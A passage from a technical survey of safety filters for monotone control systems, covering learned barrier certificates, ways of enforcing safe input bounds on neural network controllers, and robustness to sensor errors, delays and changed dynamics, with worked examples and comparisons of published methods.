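Every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. This fits one corner for each variable's safety limit plus three runs of about K steps, so a few boxes must have been enough to describe everything else. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator calls grows at most linearly with n if the number of boxes does not grow with n. A system that requires splitting boxes along many variables would bring back the exponential growth.

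The paper compares the method with a search for counterexamples and with a method based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much the dynamics can change between two samples. All three succeeded on a population model with two variables, where the new method used 9 samples, the counterexample search 1,000 and the Lipschitz method a million. On the same model with three or more variables, and on all the large systems, neither of the other methods completed a proof within 12 hours or the available memory. But neither of them uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much that assumption helps. The single-run tests of Saoud and Arcak, which do use it, would be a closer comparison. A separate experiment on the population and traffic models in the table supports the choice of network, since an ordinary network with nonnegative weights and an older min–max design both failed to produce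 a certificate within 12 hours under the same conditions.

For a runtime filter, the learned certificate B is more useful than the learned controller. The theory requires the controller to apply higher inputs in higher states, but the maximal safe input ū falls as the state rises, so the controller can't follow ū unless ū is constant. Finding some safe controller is also easy in a fully monotone system, because the lowest input is always safe if any input is. The filter can instead derive its upper bound from B, though this is slower when K is large. With K = 1, it only has to evaluate B in the next state. With a larger K, B ≤ δ in one state no longer guarantees B ≤ δ in the next, so the filter also has to simulate the controller for K − 1 more steps and check B after each.

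### Certificates from recorded runs

Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues do without the simulator and use only recorded runs, some of which may be unsafe. Given a recorded run x̃(0), x̃(1), x̃(2) and so on, they look for the last time t at which the recorded state was at or above a given state x, and define

P(x) = 1/(t + 1).

P is zero if there is no last time, and a constant greater than 1 if the recorded run was never above x. Suppose x ≤ x̃(t) and the system has no disturbances. One step later, the system is at or below x̃(t + 1), so the last time increases by at least one. P therefore never rises as the system moves, as a barrier certificate requires. A second function, Q, does the same for recorded states at or below x. An optimiser then searches for a weighted sum of these functions, with nonnegative weights and a constant, that is at most zero in the starting states and positive in the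 unsafe ones. As before, it tests only the corners of boxes.

If a known controller π produced the run, the argument for P holds for every input at or below π(x), and the argument for Q holds for every input at or above π(x). A run therefore gives an upper bound on the input if its P has a positive weight in the certificate, and a lower bound if its Q does. A filter may choose any input between these bounds, and Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues suggest using the one closest to the input the original controller would have applied.

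One test of this method uses two road segments with densities between 0 and 10. A state is unsafe if either density is above 9 or both are below 1. The first input is the traffic entering the first segment, and the second is the share of its outflow that continues into the second segment. The data come from two runs of 1,000 steps that start in unsafe states, one with constant inputs (9, 0.6) and the other with (9, 0.5). The optimiser finds a certificate in 0.2 seconds. The upper bound is (9, 0.6) and the lower bound is (9, 0.5), so the inflow must be exactly 9 and the share may vary between 0.5 and 0.6.

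These bounds are the same in every state because the recorded controllers were constant. State-dependent controllers would give state-dependent bounds, but the theory again requires controllers that apply higher inputs in higher states. The resulting upper bound can therefore only rise with the state, while ū falls, so the method can find safe limits but can't recover ū unless ū is constant. More runs don't always help either, because each run with a positive weight adds another limit on the input, and together the limits may rule out every input.

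The other example verifies a population model with five species from two runs of 400 steps, which took 7.3 seconds. The stated aim is to keep each species within a safe range. But the unsafe set contains only states in which all five populations are below 2 or all five are above 8 (on a scale up to 10), so the certificate doesn't exclude the collapse of a single species. Two runs are enough data here, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Covering the starting states alone takes about a thousand boxes of side 0.5.

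Neither example includes disturbances. To handle them, the method has to widen each recorded run by a margin that depends on how fast differences between states can grow. If a difference can grow by 1% per step, the margin after 400 steps is about 5,250 times the largest change a disturbance can cause in one step. If differences shrink by 1% per step, the margin never exceeds 100 times that change. The method therefore suits systems that settle by themselves much better than those that drift.

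### Learning the constraint itself

*Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) skips the certificate. For each state, a network outputs a vector a(x) and a number b(x), and the filter allows the inputs u with

a(x)·u ≥ b(x).

The boundary of this region is a single number, b(x)/a(x), with one input, a straight line with two, and a hyperplane with more. In the one-input case, a negative a(x) makes that number an upper bound and a positive a(x) makes it a lower bound, as with a control barrier function. For a monotone safety constraint, a(x) can't be positive, so an engineer can fix it at −1 and train only b. The fitted limit is then u ≤ −b(x), the same kind as before.

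The paper describes two ways to train the network. The supervised version takes its labels from an already verified controlled invariant set. These labels need only indicate whether an input is safe, so nobody has to find ū by bisection first. The reinforcement learning version needs no such labels. In both cases the trained network only approximates a safe constraint. If the engineers also make the learned limit monotone and know ū at the upper corners of the boxes, they can test the limit there like any other fitted limit.

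Hyperplanes are most useful when there are several inputs and no single largest safe input. For the two chargers on one cable, the rule u₁ + u₂ ≤ c(x) is already a hyperplane constraint, with a = (−1, −1) and b = −c(x). A learned hyperplane could allow every safe pair of currents, whereas fixed limits for each charger exclude at least half of them. If the frontier of safe inputs is curved, a single hyperplane also has to exclude some safe inputs.

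## How is the bound enforced on a learned controller?

Besides applying min(u, ū(x)), engineers can shrink the controller's output range to the safe range, have it sample only from safe inputs, replace unsafe inputs with the fallback input, or prove before deployment that the network never exceeds the bound. Each method is safe by the same argument, but the choice affects how the machine behaves near its limit and how well the controller learns.

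### Why one check per step is enough

If the system starts in K* and every applied input is available and no higher than ū(x), the system stays in K* forever. The proof is by induction. If the state is in K* at some step, then ū(x) is safe, and so is every lower input, because the safe inputs form a lower set. The next state is therefore also in K*, whatever the disturbance. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller picks its inputs, so it also covers a network that is still learning.

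It does assume that:

- the system starts in K*;
- the safe inputs form a lower set in every state of K*;
- the bound in use is never higher than ū(x);
- the model and the disturbance range cover everything the machine does, including between updates;
- the filter knows the state, and the actuator applies the filter's output on time;
- the safety requirement includes every harm that matters.

The proof still holds if the bound is too low, as long as the bound allows the lowest input. If the engineers can compute only a smaller controlled invariant set, the proof works with that set in place of K*. If the bound is only probably correct, the risk of an error accumulates over time. With two updates per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error in an hour is up to about 0.7 per cent.

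Published proofs have the same form. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which describes a filter for systems that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, considers two cases at each step, one where the filter is inactive because it has checked the requested input and one where it is active and applies a safe input. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer prove by induction over control cycles that a network stays safe on a trip of any length.

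### Clipping and projection

Clipping changes the request as little as safety permits. Many filters project the request onto the safe set, meaning they apply the safe input closest to it. With one input, the safe set is the interval from u_min to ū(x), so projection leaves a request inside the interval unchanged and replaces a request above ū(x) with ū(x). Projection is therefore the same as clipping for any request the actuator can carry out.

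Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, build a projection into the network's last layer. For a constraint A·u ≤ b and a network output f that violates it, the layer computes

f − A⁺(A·f − b) + (I − A⁺A)w,

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix) and w is a second network output. With one input and a positive A, the pseudoinverse is 1/A. The last term vanishes and the rest equals b/A, which is the upper bound.

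The term with w matters when there are several inputs. Suppose the two chargers on one cable request 8 and 4 amperes, but the cable can carry only 10. The closest safe pair is (7, 3), but the term with w lets the network move along the boundary to another pair, such as (8, 2), so training can determine which charger gets priority.

Plain projection onto a lower set never raises an input above its request. If it did, lowering that input back to the request would give a closer point that is still safe. The w term, however, can raise one charger's input above its request.

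Rubagotti tested a related filter on a UR5 robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. A neural network imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the arm. The filter solves a numerical optimisation problem in real time to keep the network's output within time-varying upper bounds. These bounds come from speed and separation monitoring, so they fall as the arm gets closer to the person.

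### Rescaling the whole range

Rescaling maps the controller's full range onto the safe one. If the actuator's range runs from u_min to u_max, a request u becomes

u_min + (u − u_min)·(ū(x) − u_min)/(u_max − u_min).

Suppose a car's acceleration can range from −6 to 3 m/s² and the upper bound is 1 m/s². The safe range, from −6 to 1, is 7 m/s² wide and the full range is 9 m/s² wide, so the factor is 7/9. The table shows the acceleration applied for four requests, and also covers a filter that replaces unsafe requests with full braking.

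| Request | Clipped | Rescaled | Accepted or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.56 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

All three methods are safe, but rescaling also changes requests that were already safe. A request for zero acceleration produces braking of 1.33 m/s², and the controller would have to request 1.71 m/s² to get zero. The effect of each request also changes with the bound. Rescaling is therefore a poor choice for a controller trained without it. A controller trained with it can learn the new mapping if its inputs include enough information about the state to infer the bound.

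Rescaling has the advantage of keeping different requests distinct. Clipping turns requests of 2 and 3 both into 1, while rescaling turns them into 0.22 and 1.

### Sampling below the bound

In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through rewards, the network often outputs a probability distribution over control inputs, and the program samples from it so that the controller tries different actions. The program can cut this distribution off at the upper bound and sample only from the part below it.

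With a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the same range and bound as before, about 31 per cent of the draws exceed the bound of 1. Clipping moves these draws to exactly 1, while truncation spreads their probability over the safe range in proportion to the original density. The average acceleration is about −0.4 m/s² with clipping and −1.0 m/s² with truncation, so this car drives more cautiously with truncation. It also keeps exploring below the limit, whereas with clipping it applies the limit itself in almost a third of its actions.

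The simplest way to sample is to redraw until the input is safe. This takes one or two draws here, but about 740 if the mean is 3 and the bound is −3. A program can always sample in one draw by choosing a probability uniformly between the distribution's cumulative values at u_min and ū(x), then finding the input with that cumulative probability.

### Accepting or rejecting

An accept-or-reject filter simulates one step with the requested input and checks whether the next state is in a controlled invariant set. This check does not require the value of ū(x). If the next state is outside the set, the filter applies the fallback.

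*Deterministic safety guarantees for learning-based control of monotone nonlinear systems under uncertainty* (Adamek, Heinlein and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter of this kind for monotone systems. Monotonicity makes the one-step check fast even under uncertainty, because the highest disturbance gives the highest next state, and it makes the invariant set simple to compute. That computation also produces the fallback, since showing that a set is invariant means finding inputs that keep the system in it. The resulting guarantee is deterministic rather than statistical.

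The filter rejects a safe input if it would take the system out of the computed set. To reject fewer safe inputs, Adamek and colleagues also developed a method for computing an N-step invariant set. The term usually means that the system may leave the set if it can return within N steps without violating the requirement. They illustrated the results by simulating one nonlinear monotone system.

Rejection makes a machine jerky near its limit. Suppose the car, which can brake at 6 m/s², is driving at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, so its acceleration limit is 0.9 m/s². If the controller requests 1 m/s², clipping reduces the request to 0.9 m/s², whereas rejection applies full braking for half a second. The car is then at 17 m/s with a gap of 35.75 metres, the limit is 2 m/s², and the filter accepts the same request. Half a second later, the filter rejects it again. However, each check takes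 only one simulated step, compared with about ten for a bisection, and the safe inputs don't have to form an interval.

A gentler fallback reduces the jerks. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control* (2023), a network proposes a whole sequence of inputs. If the sequence fails the check, the system continues with the rest of the last accepted sequence and appends an input from a controller known to be safe where that sequence ends. For a monotone system, this fallback works from no more states than full braking does, but it can avoid braking harder than necessary.

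*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) modifies an input that it can't verify and computes a backup trajectory along with the new input. Such planning takes comparatively little computation for monotone systems. *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (2024) simulates a plan under only the two extremes of the uncertainty, so the number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of state variables and the length of the plan.

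The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) predicts the next state, evaluates a learned certificate there, and switches to a fixed backup controller if the predicted state fails the check. It needs no planning. The formal verification uses a neural network that approximates the system under the backup controller, so the guarantee for the real system also depends on the network's approximation error.

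### What happens to the gradient

Training often adjusts a network by following the gradient of some performance measure J. Let a be the input that the filter applies when the network requests u. By the chain rule,

dJ/du = (dJ/da)·(da/du).

Under clipping, da/du is 1 below the bound and 0 above it. Under rescaling, it is (ū(x) − u_min)/(u_max − u_min) for every u, which is 7/9 in the example. This factor also approaches zero as the bound approaches full braking, where only one input is allowed.

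The vanishing gradient can stop the network from learning. Suppose the bound is 1, the best acceleration is 0, and the network requests 3, so the filter applies 1. A small change in the request doesn't change the applied acceleration, so the network gets no signal that requesting 0 would be better. Rescaling the request instead would preserve 7/9 of the gradient.

A small penalty on the excess, u − ū(x), solves this problem. The penalty lowers the request to the bound, where the ordinary gradient applies again. Since the penalty is zero for safe requests, it doesn't change which safe input is best. Another remedy is to treat da/du as 1 above the bound during training. But if the best input is higher than the bound, the request keeps rising, and the network may take a long time to bring it down when the best input changes.

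Choosing inputs at random reduces the problem. If the input is drawn from a normal distribution and then clipped, draws below the bound still provide a signal for training the mean. When the standard deviation is 2 and the bound is 1, 16 per cent of draws fall below the bound if the mean is 3, but only 0.13 per cent do if it is 7.

Many programs for this type of training compute how the probability of each action depends on the mean. For a normal distribution, this is (u − μ)/σ², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A program that clips must use the original request as u, not the applied input. With the applied input, the quantity averages −0.1 instead of zero in the example with mean 0, so training would lower the mean even if every action earned the same positive reward. A program that truncates must instead divide the density by the probability of the safe range, 0.69 in the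 example, and account for how that probability changes with the mean.

### During training or only afterwards

If a machine learns by trial and error in the real world, the filter has to be active from the beginning. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) reports an early demonstration in which a quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning and never crashed, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The filter intervened only when needed to maintain the safety guarantee or when new observations cast doubt on the model.

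Crashes in a simulator do no damage, so engineers can train the controller without the filter and add it afterwards. The controller then encounters situations that were absent from its training. For example, if a car's controller learned to brake late, the filter will brake earlier, and the controller may respond by accelerating whenever the filter stops intervening.

A drawback of training with the filter is that clipping removes any penalty for requests above the bound, so the network may learn to request full throttle and let the filter do all the braking. This is safe while the filter works, but no one could then safely remove the filter or prove that the network alone keeps its requests below the bound. The penalty on the excess helps here too.

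### A bound that trains with the controller

The trainable filter of Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test of joint training. It starts from the upper bound that a control barrier function gives for a single input,

u ≤ (L_f B + α(B)) / (−L_g B).

Zhao and colleagues replace the hand-chosen α(B) with α̃(x)·α(B), where α̃ is a second neural network trained together with the controller. When the controller's output exceeds the bound, the gradient through the controller vanishes, but the bound still depends on α̃, so training can continue by adjusting the bound.

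The projection layer chooses its output from a list of candidate points instead of solving an optimisation problem. It computes a boundary point for each constraint and for each combination of as many constraints as there are inputs. It then discards the candidates that violate another constraint and chooses the remaining one closest to the original output. With one input, the candidates are the individual bounds. The older version of the layer also computes candidates for all combinations of intermediate size, which takes longer when there are many constraints.

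The first simulation moves a point through a plane with three obstacles. The nominal controller steers the point straight toward the goal, regardless of the obstacles. The cost measures deviation from the nominal controller's commands and, for the two unsuccessful networks, also reflects a penalty for violations. The networks' figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Cost | Steps with violations | Time for the test |
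|---|---|---|---|
| Filter solving a quadratic program, α(B) = 0.1B | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| The same filter, α(B) = 10B | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| Network with a penalty only | 19 million | 2.7% | 0.4 s |
| HardNet, an earlier network with built-in constraints | 502,000 | 3.0% | 7.0 s |
| Joint training with the new layer | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

The results support building the constraint into the network instead of only penalising violations, but they are weaker evidence for joint training. The fall in cost from 379 to 226 combines the effects of a learned controller and a learned α̃, and the standard deviation between runs is 95. The computing time falls by only about a sixth. The new layer and its older version have the same cost in this test, as expected, because with two inputs there are no intermediate combinations to leave out. In a second simulation, of an aircraft with three inputs,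 the new layer was faster but had a higher average cost after the same number of training rounds.

Zhao and colleagues also compare joint training with adding a filter after training. In one example, the network with the added filter headed into a gap between obstacles and got stuck because the filter became active too late, while the jointly trained network went around. They write that the network got stuck more often with the added filter, but do not say how often. A car behind a stopped obstacle cannot go around it in this way, so joint training may have less of an advantage for a single input.

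Their safety theorem assumes that some available input satisfies all the constraints in every state. An unrestricted α̃ can violate this assumption. For the car with B = h − v²/(2b), the bound is b(γB/v − 1), and any negative γ requires harder braking than the car can produce. The theorem also assumes continuous time. A very large α̃ would let a digital controller accelerate too hard between updates, as γ = 2 did with half-second steps.

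### Bounds from a planner, then a filter without one

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* uses different safeguards during and after training. During training, a model predictive controller computes the lowest and highest safe inputs for each sampled pair of state and disturbance. The learner chooses only inputs within these bounds. It uses tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in a table instead of a neural network. A given state and disturbance always produce the same outcome, so one trial per pair is enough.

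After training, the controller no longer solves the planning problem and has no information about the disturbance. It averages the stored inputs of nearby states, giving closer states more weight. Then it checks the result against each stored step. Let x_s and u_s be the stored state and input. The filter estimates how far the next value of state variable i can be from the stored next value as

δᵢ = (1 + T·Lₓ)·|xᵢ − x_s,i| + T·L_u·|u − u_s|,

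where Lₓ and L_u are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the dynamics change with the state and with the input. The input passes if every δᵢ is no larger than the stored next state's distance from the edge of the safe set. Otherwise the controller applies a conservative default input or retrains for the current state.

For example, if T is 0.001 seconds, Lₓ is 50, L_u is 10, and the state differs from the stored one by 0.002 and the input by 0.1, then δᵢ is 0.0031. To cover an actuator delay of eight steps, the paper replaces T with 8T and also scales the constants. The change in T alone raises δᵢ to 0.0108.

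The case study is a simulated flexible wing in turbulence. The control input is the commanded flap angle, updated 1,000 times per second with an 8-millisecond delay. The paper compares the combined method with model predictive control alone and reinforcement learning alone over 1,000 runs with random gusts. Plunge is the wing's vertical displacement.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Planner alone | Learning alone | Combined |
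|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plunge | 8.0 mm | 8.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
| Time for plunge to settle | 2.47 s | 3.77 s | 2.02 s |
| Largest angle of attack | 2.28° | 2.18° | 1.73° |
| Time for angle of attack to settle | 0.83 s | 2.73 s | 0.98 s |
| Median change in flap command, as a share of the largest allowed | 0.62% | 100% | 3.43% |

The combined controller reduced the peaks most and moved the flap far more smoothly than learning alone, which typically changed the command by the maximum at each step. But the two learned controllers differ in both the training bounds and the later filter, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The paper doesn't report how often each controller violated a constraint or how often the filter used its fallback, so the results show good performance but provide little evidence about safety.

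The guarantee also has gaps. It covers only the next one or two steps, and the paper does not prove that the safe states form a controlled invariant set, so safety at later steps does not follow by induction. The formula for δᵢ leaves out differences in the other state variables. If the stored state has the same plunge and input but a plunge velocity 0.1 m/s lower, the formula gives no difference in plunge after one step, though the true difference is 0.1 millimetres. The filter estimates the Lipschitz constants from small changes around the current state, which can miss steeper slopes nearby. Estimating them also requires evaluating the dynamics, although the paper describes the deployed controller as independent of the model.

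The training bounds depend on monotonicity because the learner may choose any input between them. For the wing, the paper assumes monotonicity only locally. Where monotonicity fails, as in control reversal, an input between the bounds can be unsafe, and interpolating between stored inputs won't reveal this. The paper's conclusions list wind-tunnel tests as a next step.

### Proof before deployment

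A proof that the network never exceeds the bound makes the runtime filter unnecessary, as long as the model is right. Teuber and colleagues start from a control envelope, a rule that defines which inputs are permitted in each state without choosing one. They verify the envelope once with the theorem prover KeYmaera X and then check whether the network always stays within it.

Their running example is a car that follows a leader driving at constant speed. Let h be the gap, v the speed at which the car closes in, a its acceleration towards the leader, B its braking limit and T the longest time between decisions. (The paper's main text and appendix use opposite signs for the acceleration.) The invariant is h > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bh, which for a closing car means that full braking can still prevent a crash. Full braking is always permitted. Any other acceleration must satisfy

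h − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B),

and another condition covers cars that stop closing in before the step ends. Apart from the strict inequality, this is the earlier formula for the largest safe acceleration, so the envelope amounts to an upper bound on a.

A verification program then searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's output violates the envelope. If there is none, the car never crashes. The program can ignore states outside the invariant, because the induction shows that the car never reaches them.

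Standard verifiers for neural networks accept only linear conditions, but the conditions here are quadratic. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between linear pieces and split the problem into linear queries. These queries can report false violations, but a ReLU network is exactly linear around each reported violation, so a solver can check the original quadratic condition there using only as many variables as the network has inputs. With this check, the method misses no violations and reports no false ones.

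The example uses two trained networks, with T = 0.1 and accelerations between −100 and 100. If the units are metres and seconds, the car could brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the example tests the method rather than a realistic car. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network, with four layers of 64 units, output unsafe accelerations in about 3 per cent of its input space. One simulated crash resulted from an unsafe acceleration at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, where the formula above required braking at 21.6 or harder.

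Teuber and colleagues also used the list of violations to retrain the network, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the verifier could certify the network everywhere except for gaps below 0.08 at very low relative speeds, where an emergency-braking controller can take over at runtime.

Four tools that simulate the network and the car together for a limited time were tested for comparison. Only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009 per cent of the state space.

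The same method found many more faults in a harder problem: networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight, with one network for each of eight previous advisories. Two were safe, though the analysis left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with violations. In one case, the network told a climbing pilot to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. An airship's steering controller had performed very well in tests, but the proof attempt showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, under winds that rarely occur.

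These aircraft networks have 270 ReLU units each, the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of units. The proof of the envelope remains valid after the network is retrained, but the network itself has to be checked again.

Monotonicity allows a simpler check when ū is known. As with a fitted limit, the engineers can divide K* into boxes and use the bound at each box's upper corner q. The network need not be monotone if a verifier proves that its output never exceeds ū(q) in the box. Standard verifiers can handle this check because comparing the output with a constant is a linear condition. A box at the edge of K* may extend beyond the set, where no bound exists. The engineers can train the network to brake fully in those boxes or leave them to a runtime fallback.

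## Does the bound survive sensor errors, delays, changed dynamics and attack?

The proof that a filter keeps a system in K* assumes exact measurements, an actuator that responds on time, and a model that still describes the machine. If the errors and delays have known limits, the filter can use the bound for the worst state that fits the data, which monotonicity makes easy to compute. This method fails when the error has no known limit, for example because the brakes have worn or an attacker has falsified a measurement.

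### Sensor errors

Suppose a car's sensors report a gap of 50 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 metre and 0.5 m/s. The true state lies in a box, with gaps from 49 to 51 metres and speeds from 19.5 to 20.5 m/s, and the filter must choose an input that is safe everywhere in it. Since ū never rises as the state rises, it is smallest at the highest corner of the box, where the gap is shortest and the speed is highest, so the filter only has to evaluate ū there. The braking formula gives a limit of 2.0 m/s² at that corner, compared with 3.6 m/s² at the measured state.

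Most of the loss comes from error in the speed measurement. An exact speedometer would raise the limit to 3.1 m/s², while an exact distance sensor would raise it only to 2.5 m/s².

The highest corner may lie outside K*, where ū is undefined. For example, if the sensors measure 34 metres and 20 m/s, the corner is at 33 metres and 20.5 m/s, and the car would need 35 metres to stop from that speed. The filter then applies full braking, which is safe whenever the true state is in K*. The car therefore stays in K* despite the measurement errors, which only make it drive more cautiously.

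*A separation principle for a class of hybrid automata* (Del Vecchio, Verma and Malisoff, 2009) proves that if the dynamics preserve an order, engineers can treat estimating the state and choosing safe inputs as separate problems. *Computation of Safety Control for Uncertain Piecewise Continuous Systems* (Hafner and Del Vecchio) likewise finds that the rule for choosing inputs has the same structure with imperfect measurements as with perfect ones. *Computational Tools for the Safety Control* (Hafner and Del Vecchio, 2011) describes the problem with imperfect measurements as prohibitively hard for general nonlinear systems. For two agents with order-preserving dynamics, it gives an explicit solution computable in linear time and reports a test on a hardware model of a roundabout.

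When two vehicles meet at a left turn, some of the possible states may require the car to go first and others may require it to wait. No single input is then safe in all of them, even if the car could avoid a collision from each state individually. Ghaemi and Del Vecchio (2011) give necessary and sufficient conditions for steering a whole set of possible states away from danger. This problem does not arise with a monotone safety constraint, such as the one for a car behind an obstacle, because the same fallback works in every state of K*.

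When several machines share a space, the worst case can combine high states of one with low states of the others. A robot that has to let another pass is in most danger if it is farther ahead than it seems and the other is farther behind. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) computes a robot's largest safe control from the highest state in its own set of possible states and the lowest states in the other robots' sets. The paper proves that robots under these limits always remain in states from which braking is safe.

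### Where the boxes come from

A single measurement confines the state to a box, and a model can narrow that box. Suppose a car's speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, and the car then brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second. The model puts its new speed between 18.5 and 19.5 m/s. If the speedometer now reads 19.3 m/s, with an error of up to 0.5 m/s, the speed is also between 18.8 and 19.8 m/s. The speed must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18.8 and 19.5 m/s, a range 0.7 m/s wide instead of 1 m/s. For a monotone system, the prediction takes two runs of the model, one from the lowest corner of the box and one from the highest.

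An interval observer also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the state, but corrects both with each measurement through a fixed gain. It can estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) designs one for systems in which a neural network is part of the dynamics or is the controller. To bound the network's output, the observer computes each unit's upper bound from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights, much as a decomposition function does for a mixed monotone system.

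For a system with linear part Ax, measurements Cx and correction gain L, the matrix A − LC must have no negative entries, so that neither bound can cross the true state. It must also be stable, so that the box doesn't grow without limit. The width δ of the box follows

δ⁺ = (A − LC)δ + |L|δ_v + δ_w + δ_N,

where δ_v, δ_w and δ_N are the widths of the ranges for the measurement noise, the disturbance and the network's output. With one variable, A = C = 1, L = 0.5, a noise range of 1, a disturbance range of 0.1 and no network, the width settles at 1.2. This is wider than the range from the latest measurement alone, so a filter should use only the overlap of the two.

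In continuous time, only the off-diagonal entries of A − LC must be nonnegative, as in the derivative test for monotonicity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* that a box can always contain the true state and still become too wide to be useful, so their design includes a separate condition that limits the estimation error.

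Lan tests the discrete-time observer in a simulation of adaptive cruise control with a neural network as the controller. If the observer predicts that the gap could fall to 5 metres or less at the next step, the car brakes at 3 m/s². This braking prevents a collision that otherwise occurs. However, the simulated noise never exceeds 0.001 in any measurement, so the test doesn't show how often a realistic box would cause unnecessary braking. A fixed distance of 5 metres also can't replace K*.

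### Delays

If a command takes effect 0.2 seconds after the measurement, the bound for the measured state is out of date. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, the filter would allow an acceleration of 3.6 m/s². A car that holds its speed during the delay is 46 metres away when it begins to accelerate. If it accelerates at 3.6 m/s² for half a second and then brakes fully, it still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

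The filter can avoid this by predicting the highest state the system could reach before the new input takes effect, and evaluating ū there. The prediction uses the highest disturbance and the commands already sent to the actuator but not yet in effect. If the filter has no record of these commands, the prediction has to use the highest available input in their place. The table gives the limits in m/s² for a measured distance of 50 metres and a measured speed of 20 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 4 m/s².

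| Measurements | No delay | 0.2 s delay, earlier command was zero | 0.2 s delay, earlier command unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s | 2.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

A record of the earlier command is worth 1.8 m/s² in both rows and needs almost no memory.

The guarantee then applies to the predicted state instead of the measured one. If the predicted state is in K* when the filter starts, the filter chooses an input that keeps the next predicted state in K* under the highest disturbance. Any smaller disturbance leads to a lower prediction, which is also in K*. The fallback therefore always takes effect in time, even though it is delayed too. The starting condition is stricter than without a delay, because the car must still be able to stop after 0.2 seconds in which the filter cannot influence it.

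If the delay varies, the filter also can't predict how long each command will act before the next one replaces it. The simplest solution is to make the delay constant by having the actuator apply each command only after the longest possible delay has passed.

### Changed dynamics

If worn brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s² instead of 6, the correct acceleration limit at 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle is zero. A filter that still uses 6 allows 3.6 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at almost 9 m/s.

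An engineer who expects such wear can assume the weakest plausible brakes from the start, as with any uncertain quantity whose worst value is known, but a new car will then drive as cautiously as a worn one. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* that such margins must be tight to avoid excessive caution and therefore can't cover large changes. They propose updating the filter, which they call a shield, whenever the system changes.

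The method monitors whether the shield is consistent with the other engineering models of the machine. The shield's parameters are the available inputs, the dynamics and the set of safe states. For each engineering model, a function gives all the parameters that the model permits, and the shield is consistent if every model permits its parameters. When someone changes a model, for instance by entering a higher mass, an automatic rule derives new parameters for the shield. A neural network controller has no parameters that an engineer could compare with a model in this way, so the method checks its performance instead and fine-tunes or retrains the network if the performance is too low.

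Stolz and colleagues tested the effect of changed dynamics on a simulated vehicle that steers between ten round obstacles to a goal. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle at or above the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the maximum braking force. They trained five controllers with m = 1 and F = 2, then varied the braking force and the maximum accelerating force between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6. They ran each controller 100 times in each setting.

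With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses, as the formula predicts, since a vehicle with a quarter of the braking force needs four times the distance to stop. With the updated shield, no collisions occurred in any setting. The shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak, and the vehicle reached its goal more often when they were strong. Fine-tuning or retraining the controllers helped when the accelerating force was high but made little difference otherwise, which Stolz and colleagues partly attribute to the simplicity of the vehicle.

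The experiment shows that a shield with correct parameters is safe, but not that the method can detect worn brakes. The only other model was the simulation, which supplied the exact new values. On a real car, someone would first have to measure and record the change. Cars rarely brake fully in ordinary driving, so there may be less recent evidence for maximum braking, the shield's most important parameter, than for any other.

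A correct update can also arrive too late. At 20 m/s with a gap of 36 metres, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² is in K*, but one that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the estimate is corrected from 6 to 5 m/s² at that moment, the collision is already unavoidable. Testing the brakes before the journey avoids this problem.

During the journey, the filter can compare each measured state with the range that the model predicted. A state outside the range means that something is wrong, which could be the model, a sensor or the assumed limits on the disturbance. However, a fault can go undetected if the state stays inside the range. For example, if worn brakes deliver five sixths of every commanded deceleration, a command of −2 m/s² leaves the car only 0.17 m/s too fast after half a second, which a speedometer with an error of 0.5 m/s can't detect in one step.

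### Monitoring a learned certificate

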